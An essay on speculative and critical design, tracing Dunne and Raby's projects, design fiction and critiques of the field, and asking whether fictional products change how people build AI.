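# Speculative and critical design: do they change how designers think about AI?

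## What speculative and critical design are, and what they are meant to change

Speculative design and critical design are closely related ways of using design to make people think about technology. A designer makes a product that nobody intends to sell, or a fragment of an imagined future, and shows it to people, hoping they will argue about it. It may be an object in a gallery, a short film, a newspaper from 2040 or the manual for a machine that does not exist. Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who taught at the Royal College of Art in London, gave critical design its name and much of its vocabulary. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, adopted the practice from about 2000. Since then, people who work on artificial intelligence have tried it too, often in workshops, to notice possible harms while a product is still an idea.

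Those workshops are meant to lead people who build AI to build it differently afterwards. The claim that they do is much stronger than the claim that a fictional product makes people think, and the two are easy to confuse.

### One invented app, seen four ways

*Critical Design FAQ* (Dunne and Raby) defines critical design as the use of speculative proposals to challenge what people take for granted about everyday products. Dunne and Raby call it an attitude more than a method. They call its opposite affirmative design, which accepts things as they are and includes nearly all products on sale. Speculative design explores possible futures. *Speculative Everything* (Dunne and Raby, 2013) describes scenarios that often begin with a what-if question and help people discuss which futures they do and don't want. Design fiction places a fictional product in a story or an invented world to show its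 consequences.

Suppose a company wants to sell employers an app that films job applicants answering five questions and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An affirmative design team would accept the score and improve the rest of the product, making the upload faster, the recruiter's page clearer and the rejection email kinder.

A critical designer would question the underlying assumption that a number can stand for a person. She might build a handsome, working box that the applicant puts on the interviewer's desk, where it scores the interviewer aloud on the scale used to score the applicant. She would want people to discuss why nobody would buy it.

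A speculative designer would place the app in an imagined future, probably more than one. In one future, every employer uses the same scorer, and a bad result at nineteen follows a person to retirement. In another, applicants own their scores and can refuse to show them. The designer might exhibit a school timetable from the first future, with a weekly lesson in keeping one's face still. Bernd Hopfengaertner's *Belief Systems* (2009), which Dunne and Raby discuss, is similar. In one of its six scenarios, a woman studies the muscle groups in her own face so that she can stop revealing her feelings to machines.

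Someone writing a design fiction would produce one well-made item from that world, such as the app's help page, with an entry on what to do when a score expires and small print about applicants who have had a stroke. Readers would work out the rest of that world from the item.

These kinds of design overlap. *Speculative Design in HCI* (Wong and Khovanskaya, 2018) uses one label for both speculative and critical design, and Dunne and Raby define one in terms of the other. "Critical" mostly refers to the designer's attitude and "speculative" to the subject matter, while design fiction is a form that either can take. *Between Wit and Reason* (Malpass, 2013) separates the types by the kind of satire each uses, and adds associative design, which alters familiar objects in unfamiliar ways.

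Three related approaches share some of these aims but work differently. Value sensitive design identifies the values of everyone a technology affects and builds those values into the technology. A team using it on the interview app would consult rejected applicants as well as recruiters, then change the app. Adversarial design takes a side in a political conflict, for instance with a tool that lets applicants pool their scores and expose a biased employer. Reflective design prompts people to examine their own thinking as they make or use a real product, for instance with a screen that asks the recruiter for her own judgement before it shows her the score.

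### Affirmative and critical

*Speculative Everything* opens with a two-column list. Column A describes design as most people understand it: it solves problems, provides answers, serves industry and treats people as consumers. Column B describes the work Dunne and Raby found themselves doing, which finds problems, asks questions, serves society and treats people as citizens. They meant B to sit beside A, not replace it, and hoped that columns C, D and E would follow.

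The contrast is less sharp in practice than in writing. Dunne and Raby concede that all good design is critical in a small way, because a designer starts by finding fault with the thing she is redesigning. They object that the faults designers look for are too narrow. Raby (2003) compared ordinary electronic products to Hollywood movies, which offer easy pleasure and conformist values and leave the status quo unchanged. On this view, a team could spend years perfecting the interview app and never ask whether anyone should score applicants at all.

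Dunne and Raby expect change to come mostly through the public. In a consumer society, they argue, a possible future becomes real when somebody pays for it, so people who have learned to question products can refuse some futures and demand others. They add that designers often overestimate the power of design, and that protests and boycotts may still do more. They say little about engineers inside technology companies. A company that runs a speculative workshop for its own staff is therefore testing a different theory of change, in which the people whose thinking changes also have some control over the product. That should make the effect on products more direct, though it also brings in the company's interests.

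### Where the terms came from

Dunne and Raby suggest that the Victorian designer William Morris may have been the first to make critical design objects in the present sense, since his work embodied values at odds with those of his time. The predecessors they name most often are the radical studios of the 1960s and 1970s: Archizoom and Superstudio in Italy, and Archigram in Britain. Domus' *States of Design 04* (2011), a survey of the field, includes *Lassù*, a 1975 performance by the Italian designer Alessandro Mendini. Dunne and Raby say this radical spirit faded in the 1980s, when design became thoroughly commercial, and faded further after 1989, when the end of the Cold War seemed to leave designers no alternative to the market to work towards.

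Dunne and Raby coined "critical design" in the mid-1990s, as researchers at the Royal College of Art. The term first appeared in print in Dunne's *Hertzian Tales* (1999), and then in *Design Noir* (2001), which he wrote with Raby. A 1997 project by Dunne and the researcher William Gaver foreshadowed later work in HCI. It was an inflatable pillow whose screen responded to the electromagnetic signals around it. Wong and Khovanskaya recount that its makers said they wanted to stimulate people's imaginations, not test the pillow's usability. Dunne and Raby later moved gradually towards the word "speculative", partly to present the work as a way of generating possibilities. In the second edition of *Design Noir*, Twemlow (2021) describes a field that many other designers had since entered.

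Design fiction has a separate origin. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005, almost by accident, while explaining how design thinking had affected his prose. Four years later Julian Bleecker developed it in an essay, which he introduced on his studio's site as "making things that tell stories" (Near Future Laboratory, *Design Fiction*, 2009). He was responding to a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had argued that science fiction helps shape the technology that follows it.

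Sterling's later definition, in Slate's *Bruce Sterling on design fictions* (2012), is the one most people quote: "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". "Diegetic" is a film studies term meaning "inside the world of the story", so a diegetic prototype is a device that works only for the characters. Sterling's example was the flat tablet in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which later came up in the patent dispute between Apple and Samsung. He distinguished this from a hoax, which tries to make people believe that the thing exists. Lindley and Coulton's *Back to the Future* turns the definition into a usable test, in which a design fiction must create a story world, prototype something within it, and do so to open a space for discussion.

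Some projects sit close to Sterling's line. In 2014, signs in the restrooms of CHI, the main HCI conference, announced that the toilets were analysing visitors' waste for drugs, alcohol and medical conditions. A public online feed showed simulated results. The makers, whose project Wong and Khovanskaya use as a leading example, wanted to start a conversation about surveillance and consent, and for that they needed visitors to take the signs seriously, at least for a minute.

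### Companies do it too

Wong and Khovanskaya offer an alternative to the usual history of speculative design, which runs through art schools. The first paper they found in the main computing archive with "speculative design" as a keyword came from Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre, in 2000. An eight-person group there had built a museum exhibit on the future of reading, which included a device that readers tilted to move through a document. A Xerox marketing division helped pay for the exhibit.

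Companies had been presenting imagined futures for much longer. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors' Futurama exhibit carried visitors over a huge model of an America criss-crossed by fast roads. Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a professor talking to an artificial assistant on his computer. AT&T, Sun Microsystems, Google and Amazon made similar films. Like design fiction, these films show characters using a fictional product in a fictional day.

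In *Vapourworlds and Design Fiction*, Coulton and Lindley (2017) argue that corporate visions and design fictions differ in intention. One sign of a corporate vision, they point out, is that everything in it looks new, because an older device would raise questions about repair, compatibility and failure. A company film also tends to present its future as the only one, while a design fiction is supposed to present one of several. A film about the interview app would show a smiling applicant getting a job offer in forty seconds and leave out the person who scored 31.

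Wong and Khovanskaya think speculative design gained a foothold in companies because it resembled things that companies already did. They think nothing in the method itself makes it critical, so the criticism has to come from what people do with it. They regard this ambiguity as an opportunity, since a researcher can use a familiar format to raise an awkward question in a meeting. However, a firm can also adopt the format without asking such questions.

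Their examples suggest how hard it is to affect a company's decisions. Bruce Tognazzini, who led Sun's 1994 film *Starfire*, recalled that he and others had earlier made cheap video vignettes at Apple, which had virtually no effect on the company's direction because managers could not see past the poor production. He raised money for *Starfire* from marketing and sales staff, who wanted to see "happy people basking in the warm glow of a computer that always works", so the version that had a chance of influence was a flattering one. The largest effect reported in this material also came from a sales pitch, Futurama, which Coulton and Lindley credit with a significant influence on American transport policy. However, they offer no comparison, and the United States might well have built its expressways without the ride.

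### Probable, plausible, possible, preferable

Many speculative designers explain their work with a diagram of cones that fan out from the present. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the diagram to Norman Henchey's 1978 four-part classification, Charles Taylor's 1990 "cone of plausibility", and a 1994 version by Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold. Dunne and Raby first saw the diagram in 2009, when the futurist Stuart Candy showed it at the Royal College of Art, and they adapted it for their book.

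The narrowest cone holds probable futures, which are likely to happen if nothing dramatic intervenes. More employers buying interview software next year is one example. Most designers work in this cone. Plausible futures could happen given how the world works now. For example, a court might make vendors pay applicants whom their software wrongly rejected. Possible futures, such as employers abandoning interviews and assigning jobs by lottery, need a longer chain of events. Dunne and Raby say a possible future must break no scientific law and must have a believable path from today. They treat anything beyond that as fantasy and leave it alone.

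Preferable futures differ from the other categories because they depend on what somebody wants. Dunne and Raby draw them as a cone across the probable and the plausible, and say that at present mainly government and industry decide what is preferable. Voros would let people prefer anything they can imagine, however outlandish. He also treats every category as a judgement made in the present, so an idea can move between them, as the Moon landing did after once seeming preposterous.

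Critics have mostly criticized the preferable cone. Coulton and Lindley report Simon Bowen's objection that the diagram promotes an elite's idea of a better world, and add their own, that it gives everybody the same past and present. A recruiter and an applicant whom software has rejected forty times start from different points, and a workshop made up only of the app's developers will tend to draw the cone from the developers' own position.

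### Why act early

The usual argument for doing any of this before a product exists comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who set it out in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The difficulty is partly financial and partly political, since, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in the technology have by then grown up around it. Removing the score from the interview app takes an afternoon while the app is a sketch, but it means breaking contracts once two thousand employers have rebuilt their hiring around it.

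Speculation is supposed to help with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma by giving people something like foresight while change is still easy. One objection is that an invented future contains no new information. A team can imagine that applicants will train their faces for the camera, but that doesn't make it likely, and Collingridge argued that early knowledge is too thin to justify control. However, the team may already have relevant knowledge that it hasn't applied. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling note that experience with similar decisions can warn against big mistakes even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will behave. Anyone who has watched schools teach to a test has some idea of how people change when they are scored, and a story could bring that to mind.

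Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge mostly advised decision-makers to keep several options open and to favour technology that tolerates error and that people can correct later, rather than to rely on prediction. If he was right, a speculative workshop could succeed without producing an accurate forecast, for example by leading to a decision to let employers switch the score off.

### Five steps from a story to a product

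For a fictional product to change a real one, people must engage with the fiction, name a concern they did not have before, and intend to act on it. Then a project decision must change, and finally the product. Each step requires its own kind of evidence, and at each step an ordinary cause unrelated to the fiction could produce the same evidence.

| Step | What would count as evidence | What else could produce it |
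|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Attendance, time spent, a survey in which people rate the session | Novelty, or a good host |
| New concern | Lists of harms that the same people write before and after | An extra hour of thinking about the product |
| Intention | A stated plan with a date and a person responsible | A wish to please the organisers |
| Changed project decision | A dated specification, ticket or set of minutes that departs from the earlier plan and gives a reason | A new law, a budget cut, a customer's complaint |
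| Changed product | Release notes, or a comparison of the shipped version with the earlier design | A change the team had already scheduled |

The right-hand column is why a study needs a comparison group. Suppose the interview app's developers list four possible harms, spend an hour with a fictional help page from 2035, and then list nine. A similar team gets the same request and spends the hour with the ordinary product description, and its list grows from four to eight. The hour of thinking then accounts for four of the first team's five new harms, and the fiction for one. Without the second team, the fiction would seem to have added all five. The one harm it did add might still be the one that matters, so someone who doesn't know which team wrote which list should judge the lists for quality as well as length.

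It also matters who ends up in which group. Developers who volunteer for a workshop on the harms of hiring software probably worried about those harms beforehand, so comparing them with colleagues who did not attend will show a difference that the workshop did not cause. Assigning people at random removes this selection effect on average, but companies seldom like to assign their product teams that way.

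The later steps are harder to study because fewer teams reach them. Suppose a hundred teams engage with a fiction and half drop out at each later step. Fifty name a new concern, twenty-five form an intention, twelve or thirteen change a decision, and about six ship something different. A researcher needs far more than a hundred teams, followed for months, to compare those six with the changes that would have happened anyway. Sixty people can give sixty survey answers about intention, but if they work in ten teams, they make only ten sets of project decisions.

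A changed product is also weak evidence if nobody can connect the change to the criticism. Dunne and Raby describe *Algue*, a set of plastic, plant-like pieces that began as an installation by the designers Ronan and Erwan Bouroullec and became a best-seller for the furniture maker Vitra. This experimental idea reached the shops, but it was about form and did not challenge how Vitra does business. The equivalent for the interview app would be a team that borrows the typeface from the fictional help page but keeps the app's score.

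Dunne and Raby never promised to meet a standard like this one. In the *FAQ*, their answer to what critical design is for begins "Mainly to make us think". In *Speculative Everything*, they ask how to measure its success, list possible criteria from subtlety to impact, and wonder whether anyone should measure it at all. That seems fair enough for a gallery piece, since few people judge a novel by measuring its effect on readers. It is less fair when a company presents a speculative workshop as part of how it makes its AI responsible, because the company is then claiming that the later steps happen.

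## Dunne and Raby's Placebo objects and robots

Most people encounter critical design in a museum or a book. In 2001 Dunne and Raby tried to get around that by lending odd pieces of furniture to members of the public in London, then visiting to interview them about what had happened. Six years later they made four robots for exhibition. Those stayed in galleries, and there is little record of them beyond where they were shown.

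### Eight things to borrow

In 2000 the V&A, a museum of art and design in London, commissioned Placebo, a project about the electromagnetic fields that phones, televisions and other devices spread through a home. Dunne & Raby wanted to collect the stories people tell about these fields, such as picking up the radio through a tooth filling, and said they were not interested in whether the stories were true. They built eight plain MDF objects so that people would talk about living with them rather than about how they were made.

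| Object | What it does |
|---|---|
| Loft | Stores precious things in a lead-lined box at the top of a ladder |
| Compass table | Twenty-five compasses in the top twitch or spin when someone puts down a phone or laptop |
| Electro-draught excluder | Stands between a person and a television or computer as a foam-lined shield |
| Electricity drain | Lets a naked sitter discharge "accumulated" electricity through the earth pin of a plug |
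| GPS table | Displays its coordinates or the word "lost" |
| Nipple chair | Two nodules in the back vibrate when fields pass through the sitter |
| Parasite light | Works only inside the field that leaks from another device |
| Phone table | Silences a phone in its drawer and glows green when somebody rings |

Twemlow points out that none of the Placebo objects removed or counteracted any radiation. Like a sugar pill, they could at most make someone feel better.

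Dunne and Raby called the loans adoptions. They advertised for adopters in a London listings magazine, at an event at the V&A, and in the windows of Selfridges, the department store where the collection was on show that spring. Applicants filled in a questionnaire. *Are Friends Electric?* (King, 2002) quotes one question, which asked whether electronic objects had ever caused "unusual situations between family members (or pets) or visitors". Each adopter kept an object for about a month. At the end, Raby and the photographer Jason Evans visited the adopters to interview them and photograph them with the object, acting out their own ideas.

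Neither the designers' description nor Twemlow's history gives the number of households. Only one of each object existed, so at most eight homes could have had one at a time. The accounts by King, Twemlow and the journalist Alex Wiltshire describe only four homes in total.

### What the adopters said

Tracey, who borrowed the phone table, told Raby that she had once waited hours for it to glow before finding that her flatmate had unplugged it. Neil had the nipple chair. He decided that it was happier when it vibrated slowly, and that it liked company, since it calmed down when more people were in the room. His friend Sophie had recently gone back to Canada, and when she rang, he held the phone to the chair so that she could hear how it was getting on. In a caption to Raby's text, however, Neil says that the chair speeds up when he comes home and that he takes this as pleasure at seeing him.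 He read a mood into both the fast and the slow vibrations, and called himself a "poor deluded person" for doing so.

One father with the GPS table checked it every night and, Wiltshire reports, found it reassuring to know that the satellites were still in orbit.

Lauren Parker, a curator, and her boyfriend Jan, a musician, took the electro-draught excluder. Lauren used it to shield herself from Jan's music equipment and to make a space of her own in the bedroom, but Jan thought she was using it as a weapon against him. She said that the month had been tiring, and that the object had made her more sensitive to her surroundings and more anxious about the health risks of electronics at home. She began to dream about it getting damaged, and it did shed bits of its pink foam.

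Dunne and Raby had asked for stories, and these are good ones, but they are weaker evidence of a change of mind. King noticed that none of the adopters held extreme views about electromagnetic fields, and that the interviews mostly concern their relationships with one another. Tracey's story is about a phone call that did not come, and she might have told much the same story about an ordinary telephone.

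Lauren comes closest to having a new concern, or at least a stronger one. But she had volunteered to live with an object about electromagnetic fields, the designer who made it interviewed her, and the designers published the result in their own book. They had each applicant's questionnaire from before the loan, which might have served as a baseline, but neither King nor Twemlow mentions a comparison. Her worry also grew while she was living with a device that gave her no protection. Since Dunne and Raby had set aside whether people's beliefs about the fields were true, the project could not distinguish a sensible new worry from a baseless one.

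In 2019 Twemlow phoned Parker, who was by then senior commissioning curator at the London Museum. Such follow-up is unusual in this field. Parker said the project had helped to galvanise her newly forming interest in speculative design and had influenced several of her later exhibitions, including some in which the public adopted objects. Most projects of this kind cannot point to even a claim of changed decisions at work. But this claim rests on one person's memory after eighteen years, and she was already becoming interested in the subject. Twemlow argues that critique of this sort may have a delayed effect. She may be right, but the longer the delay, the more other events in a person's life could explain the same exhibitions.

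Dunne seems to have wanted industry to take notice. He told Wiltshire he was frustrated that he and Raby could not go to companies and tell them there was a market for "poetic, experiential devices in the home". He may have been right about the father and his table, but one contented household is little evidence of a market. Even if a manufacturer had agreed, a line of GPS tables would not have done much to challenge the way electronics companies think.

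### Four robots that want something

*Technological Dreams Series: No. 1, Robots* (2007) began as a commission from Z33, an arts centre in Belgium. Dunne & Raby imagined robots as things we would live alongside, each with its own temperament, in contrast to the old dream that robots will one day do everything for us.

Robot 1 is a red ring, 90 centimetres across and 10 high. It does its job, perhaps running the household's computers, without the owner needing to know how. Its one weakness is that strong electromagnetic fields might make it malfunction, so when someone turns on a television or uses a phone, it moves to the part of the room where the fields are weakest. The owner can stand inside the ring and enjoy the calm spot, but this is a side effect, as the robot doesn't interact with its owner.

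Robot 2 is nervous, turning its many eyes on anyone who enters the room and becoming hysterical if they come too close. In Dunne and Raby's scenario, the household uses this behaviour for home security. The robot's job follows from its temperament, whereas an ordinary manufacturer would start with the job.

The third robot has authority over people because it scans their eyes to control who can see personal data. In films an eye scan takes a glance, but this robot makes the person stare into it for a long time before it confirms their identity.

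Robot 4, the needy one, is extremely clever but cannot move by itself, so its owner has to carry it. It has developed its own language, in which listeners can still hear traces of human speech. Dunne and Raby's explanation is that manufacturers build neediness into very smart products so that people still feel in control. This is the most pointed idea in the series, because it makes the owner's sense of control a designed feature.

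Three of these four robots require people to adjust to them, by keeping a distance, standing still to be scanned or carrying the robot from room to room. The fourth, the ring, does not respond to people at all. Industry usually imagines a helpful assistant that carries out instructions and needs nothing in return. Dunne and Raby challenged that picture because they saw some of industry's visions as reductive, and in Vitra Design Museum's *Interview with Dunne & Raby*, Dunne calls anxiety "a perfectly rational response" to them.

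Curators have since found the robots prescient. *Robot 4 from the Technological Dreams Series*, a gallery label at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, connects them with Roomba vacuum cleaners and Alexa speakers, which already draw people into relations of this kind. Like Robot 4, a Roomba sometimes needs its owner's help, for instance when it gets stuck under a sofa. The resemblance does not show that the designers of either product had ever seen the robots.

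### Strange, but only slightly

Dunne and Raby thought the effect of such objects on a viewer depends on how strange they are. Raby writes that people dismiss an object that is too weird and absorb one that is not strange enough into everyday life without a thought. Science fiction tends to combine new technology with old social values. Dunne and Raby proposed combining realistic technology with unfamiliar values, so that a viewer would wonder why those values seemed unreal. In their theory, the viewer doesn't have to use the product and only needs to imagine someone else using it.

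The designer James Auger gave this idea its best-known name, the "perceptual bridge". *Why Robot?* (Auger, 2012), his doctoral thesis, argues that people will not relate to a speculation without such a bridge between the audience and the concept. One way to build it is to fit the object to the place where it would live. Auger compares two versions of the Martians in *The War of the Worlds*. In Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, they move about a house like cats. H. G. Wells's originals can barely lift themselves in Earth's gravity, and Auger thinks they are more plausible because a being from a smaller planet ought to struggle here. He applies the same reasoning to Dunne and Raby's robots, which look as if they belong in a modern living room. He says the finish of the objects and the short descriptions draw people in, and "we could imagine living with these robots".

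Much depends on who that "we" includes. Auger studied under Dunne, who also supervised the thesis, and Dunne and Raby thank him in the credits for the robots. His judgement is informed, but he offers no interviews with visitors and belongs to the same small circle as the designers.

Auger is much more useful on his own failures. His Carnivorous Domestic Entertainment Robots were five pieces of furniture that would power themselves by digesting flies and mice. They appeared on prime-time BBC television and in *Metro*, a free newspaper with 3.1 million daily readers. When he read the online comments, he found people joking about *The Matrix* or objecting to the cruelty. He concluded that the project had drawn wide attention but had not started the discussion about domestic robots that he wanted. With hindsight, he would have dropped the word "entertainment" and the coffee table that caught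 mice, since mice look too much like small pets.

An object can also be too believable. Velcro City's *contract/bridge*, a blog summary of a later paper by Auger, lists six ways to build the bridge, including letting the fiction pass as real. His example is the Audio Tooth Implant, an imaginary telephone in a molar. News organisations reported it in 2002, and CNN said in its headline that inventors had created it. Auger admits that a designer has little control over such a story once it is out. An object can therefore fail by being too believable or not believable enough, and in both cases the press coverage looks like success.

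### Where the working designers are

Neither project set out to study people who design or build technology. The only adopters whose jobs appear in these accounts are the curator and the musician. Lauren told Raby that her friends, all museum curators, had not been sceptical. Critics who call this work design for the privileged have more or less this audience in mind.

The robots reached a far larger audience. The Museum of Modern Art showed them, with a film by Noam Toran, in its exhibition *Design and the Elastic Mind* from February to May 2008, and later added them to its collection. In an audio commentary for the exhibition, Dunne says that part of the aim was to see what attracted people and what repelled them. A visitor count would not show this, and the museum's pages on the robots describe the objects and the designers' intentions but not how anyone reacted. One viewer, Sterling (2012),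 in *Mind Blowing Movies*, chose Toran's film for a series of essays on films that had profoundly affected their writers, though he found it opaque at first. Sterling coined the term "design fiction", so he was already sympathetic to this kind of work.

The exhibition record shows that people came and looked. At least one person who borrowed a Placebo object came away more worried about something and, by her own account, later worked differently in a museum.

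The little evidence about professionals is less encouraging. Dunne told Wiltshire that his work upset the audience at a conference at Cranbrook Academy of Art in Michigan much more than the artist Joep van Lieshout's apocalyptic visions did. He thought this was because people expect designers to be optimistic. For London's Science Museum, he and Raby imagined future sources of energy, including a television that ran on a hamster. A scientist on the project objected to the suggestion that new technology would make people kill hamsters, and walked out. Auger had similar but milder trouble when he showed his carnivorous robots to robotics researchers. He later decided that he had challenged too many of their assumptions at once, so no single point came through.

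In his next project, *Happylife*, he took more care. He worked with computer scientists at Aberystwyth University who were developing thermal cameras to spot smugglers at borders, and he imagined a home version that would track a family's moods on a dial. He left labels such as "happy" and "sad" off the dial because they would have been inaccurate and would have alienated the scientists. That seems sensible, but here the engineers influenced the fiction rather than the other way round. A designer who wants engineers to take part has a reason to make the fiction more agreeable to them, and may reach a better audience with a less provocative work.

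### Objects about AI, 2025 and 2026

Designers are still making critical objects, and many of the new ones concern AI. In October 2025 the architecture and design magazine Dezeen featured a project by Max Park, a recent graduate of Central Saint Martins in London. Park had given an AI model the socialist ideals of William Morris and connected it to an old sewing machine, so that the user has to work the treadle to run the model. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026), a chapter on chatbots in museums, discusses making them unreliable narrators of historical events so that visitors learn to question what a language model tells them. But it says museums may hesitate, because they depend on public authorities and wealthy funders and some visitors might take offence.

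*Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans* (Peacock, 2026), published by Dezeen in September, is the largest recent collection. Simon Weckert designed Digital Camouflage, a brightly patterned shirt, in response to a trial of AI video surveillance at a Berlin station. He found the pattern by trial and error against the software, since nobody can tell by eye what a detector will miss. The Italian start-up Cap_able knits jumpers and dresses on a similar principle. Ewa Nowak's Incognito is brass jewellery that stops cameras recognising the wearer's face. Decoy Font, from the company Mixfont, overlays two messages, of which a chatbot can read only one. Quartz is a concept for a pair of rings that two people touch together in a handshake, so that each can later check that a caller is not a deepfake.

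Most of these differ from the Placebo furniture because they are supposed to work. Peacock suggests they might soon be highly sought after. A shirt that hides its owner from a camera solves a problem for a customer, which is what Dunne and Raby said ordinary design does, although another part of the technology industry created the problem.

Nobody appears to have studied how any of the five affects the people who see or wear it, or the people who build AI. In the only test Peacock reports, Cap_able tried its clothes on object-detection software called YOLO, which either missed the wearers or classed them as dogs, zebras or giraffes. Eric Lu, Mixfont's founder, takes the response to his font as a sign that many people are tired of AI and want some defence against it. That is probably true of the people who responded, which suggests the font reached people who already felt that way. Designers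 may be such an audience too. In a survey of creative professionals in Britain that Dezeen reported in October 2025, designers were the most sceptical group, and four in five of them said that AI undermines originality.

These clothes would have to reach the engineers who build surveillance software, who might well find them interesting. But to someone who trains a person detector, a pattern that defeats it is a useful failure case, which they would normally add to the training data. The shirt could then lead to a camera that detects people wearing it. None of the makers Peacock quotes mentions having asked an engineer.

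## The Republic of Salivation dispute and AI workshops in Japan and Germany

MoMA's online project *Design and Violence*, which ran from November 2013 to May 2015, used design objects to start discussions about violence. Each post ended with a question that anyone could answer publicly, so readers could leave a record of what they thought, which museum visitors rarely do.

One post concerned *Republic of Salivation* by the London duo Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta. They imagined a state that runs short of food and rations it by the demands of each person's job. Industrial workers live mostly on starch, which lets them work longer on fewer nutrients. Burton and Nitta had exhibited the project in The Hague in 2012. Mediamatic's *The Republic of Salivation* describes a worker's living unit littered with contraband "food porn". The diet also makes the worker produce enough saliva to secretly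 brew alcohol from starch.

The design writer John Thackara wrote the post, and the question under it was "Do violent, dystopian visions ever lead to positive, substantive change?"

### The argument in the comments

In MoMA's *Republic of Salivation (Michael Burton and Michiko Nitta)* (2013), Thackara objected that the designers had thought about altering the body to live on synthetic food but showed no curiosity about why food might run out. He blamed the risk of shortage on a farming system that takes nutrients out of distant land and sends them one way, to cities. He thought the remedy lay in methods that hundreds of millions of poor farmers already use.

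Tim Parsons, the first to defend the project, replied that speculative designers don't necessarily recommend what they imagine. He wrote that Burton and Nitta wanted people to discuss famine, and that Thackara's response only proved the work was effective. That defence is too generous, because if praise and attack both count as success, no project can fail. The page has 42 comments. Nineteen people wrote about thirty of them, and most of the rest are automatic notices of links from other sites. The discussion also gives Parsons's defence little support, since few of the nineteen write about hunger at any length and they mostly argue about whether speculative design is useful.

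The sharpest objections came from a commenter who signed as Matt (the critic Matt Malpass wrote in to say it wasn't him) and from Ahmed, a designer in Karachi. Matt pointed out that prices, urban planning and food stamps already shape what people eat along lines of class and race. He argued that only a designer removed from the way most people have lived could present a controlled diet as a shocking future. Ahmed said that people in a poorer country would laugh at such projects, and that to unsettle rich people he would take them to the Chinese factory where workers assembled their iPads. He asked why designers so often show what a new product might do to its owner but leave out the people who will make it.

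James Auger, the designer of the carnivorous robots, defended the field for two weeks. He said most projects had tiny budgets, and that it was not trivial to ask how robots would change the home when companies were spending billions of dollars on them. He also lost his temper, asking, "What is this obsession with class systems?" Luiza Prado, a Brazilian doctoral student in Berlin, wrote that the question did not surprise her.

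Auger conceded that too few projects had brought policy makers, scientists and the public together for a discussion afterwards. The design scholar Cameron Tonkinwise asked the curators whether the museum planned to hold such a discussion. Jamer Hunt, one of the curators, answered that they had deliberately stayed out of the debate and that the experiment needed more time.

The dispute had consequences within design. In MoMA's *Design and Violence One Year Later* (2014), the curators named the project one of two "lightning rods" for dissent, along with Temple Grandin's curved ramp for slaughterhouses. In MAS Context's *Design and Violence*, they recalled that the debate had informed symposia about critical design, and Antonelli and Hunt (2015) included Thackara's piece in the museum's book, *Design and violence*. However, nobody in the thread reports changing their own mind about food because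 of Burton and Nitta's project.

### A warning about other people's present

Prado had been developing her own criticism with Pedro Oliveira. They expanded two online posts from 2014 into *Futuristic Gizmos, Conservative Ideals* (2015), an essay in the journal Modes of Criticism that takes the dispute as its starting point.

Prado and Oliveira begin with who makes speculative design. It began in a few northern European schools, and its designers and audience mostly belong to the educated middle classes of rich countries. When these designers imagine disaster, they imagine losing what they have. Government rations seem like a dark future to someone who has never depended on them, but Prado and Oliveira write that many people in developing countries already do, and that in the scenarios poverty "still happens somewhere else".

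Prado and Oliveira see the same limits in the pictures. The people are nearly all white, the couples are heterosexual, and nothing distinguishes rich from poor or colonisers from the people they colonised. A designer who changes only the technology implies that society is otherwise fine. Prado and Oliveira want designers to study how societies came to be arranged as they are, and to take their work out of galleries and universities. They don't want to abolish speculative design, which they think could become a strong political force.

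The best reply draws on two of the comments. A designer who signed as Linda argued that a project can't criticise everything at once, and that viewers need a familiar setting so that the one altered thing stands out. Raby had similarly argued that an object should be only slightly strange. Auger added that new technology is a problem that directly concerns designers in rich countries, where companies present only the futures that suit them. If a fiction is meant to influence the people who fund and build a technology, it makes sense to set it in a world they recognise.

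This is a good defence of stories about devices that nobody has lived with yet, but it doesn't help *Republic of Salivation* much, because rationing is not new. Cuba has issued ration books since 1962. The link between jobs and food also has a precedent, since the Soviet Union gave factory workers more bread than office workers during the Second World War. Only the synthetic food and the scientific tailoring of diets would be unfamiliar to someone who had lived through either. Parsons's fallback argument was that news of distant hunger has failed to move wealthy people, so a story in which they go hungry themselves might succeed. He could be right, but a viewer might equally come away worried about her own food rather than about people who are already hungry.

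Prado and Oliveira's wider charge is harder to assess because they describe "the great majority" of projects without counting any. Linda, who thought they exaggerated, did not count either. Prado and Oliveira also say Burton and Nitta seem unaware of existing rationing, but this is a guess.

Their objection still gives designers who work on AI a practical reason to check whether the harm they imagine is already happening. Someone who wants to warn about software that scores job applicants can talk to people it has already rejected, and a story set in 2040 is a poor substitute for that. Fiction is more useful for exploring a future in which two companies' AI agents settle a hiring decision between themselves, because few people have experienced that so far. Ahmed's question about factories also applies, since a fiction about a chatbot's users can easily omit the people who label its training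 data.

Depicting different people is not enough. A commenter signing as Betsy accused Prado of including a gay couple in an earlier project to make it look diverse. Prado said the project had addressed the field's problems only superficially. In both cases, a designer had decided how to portray other people's lives.

### Eight degrees of taking part

Many designers have responded by letting other people help create the imagined futures, an approach called participatory speculative design. In *Social dreaming together* (2022), Farias, Bendor and Van Eekelen examined 66 projects from 2003 to 2021 whose designers said they had included non-designers. They built on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks public involvement by how much power citizens get. Because Arnstein focused on decisions, they added categories for creative work.

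| Level | Category | What non-designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Spectatorship | Look at finished work | A gallery installation |
| Involvement | Reflection | Respond to finished work when designers ask | Older people in Britain discuss images of future transport, work and services |
| Involvement | Inspiration | Supply experiences that designers turn into fiction | Edinburgh residents talk about places in the city on a walk |
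| Collaboration | Generative reflection | Comment while designers can still change the work | Participants help choose three scenarios of public safety |
| Collaboration | Shared creativity | Invent ideas, which designers usually then make | Participants fill in booklets with ideas for connected devices |
| Collaboration | Shared authorship | Make the scenarios and objects too | Los Angeles residents and students make models and films about their neighbourhood |
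| Leadership | Initiative | Start the project | A community group in Seattle |
| Leadership | Ownership | Control the goals, process and results | None found |

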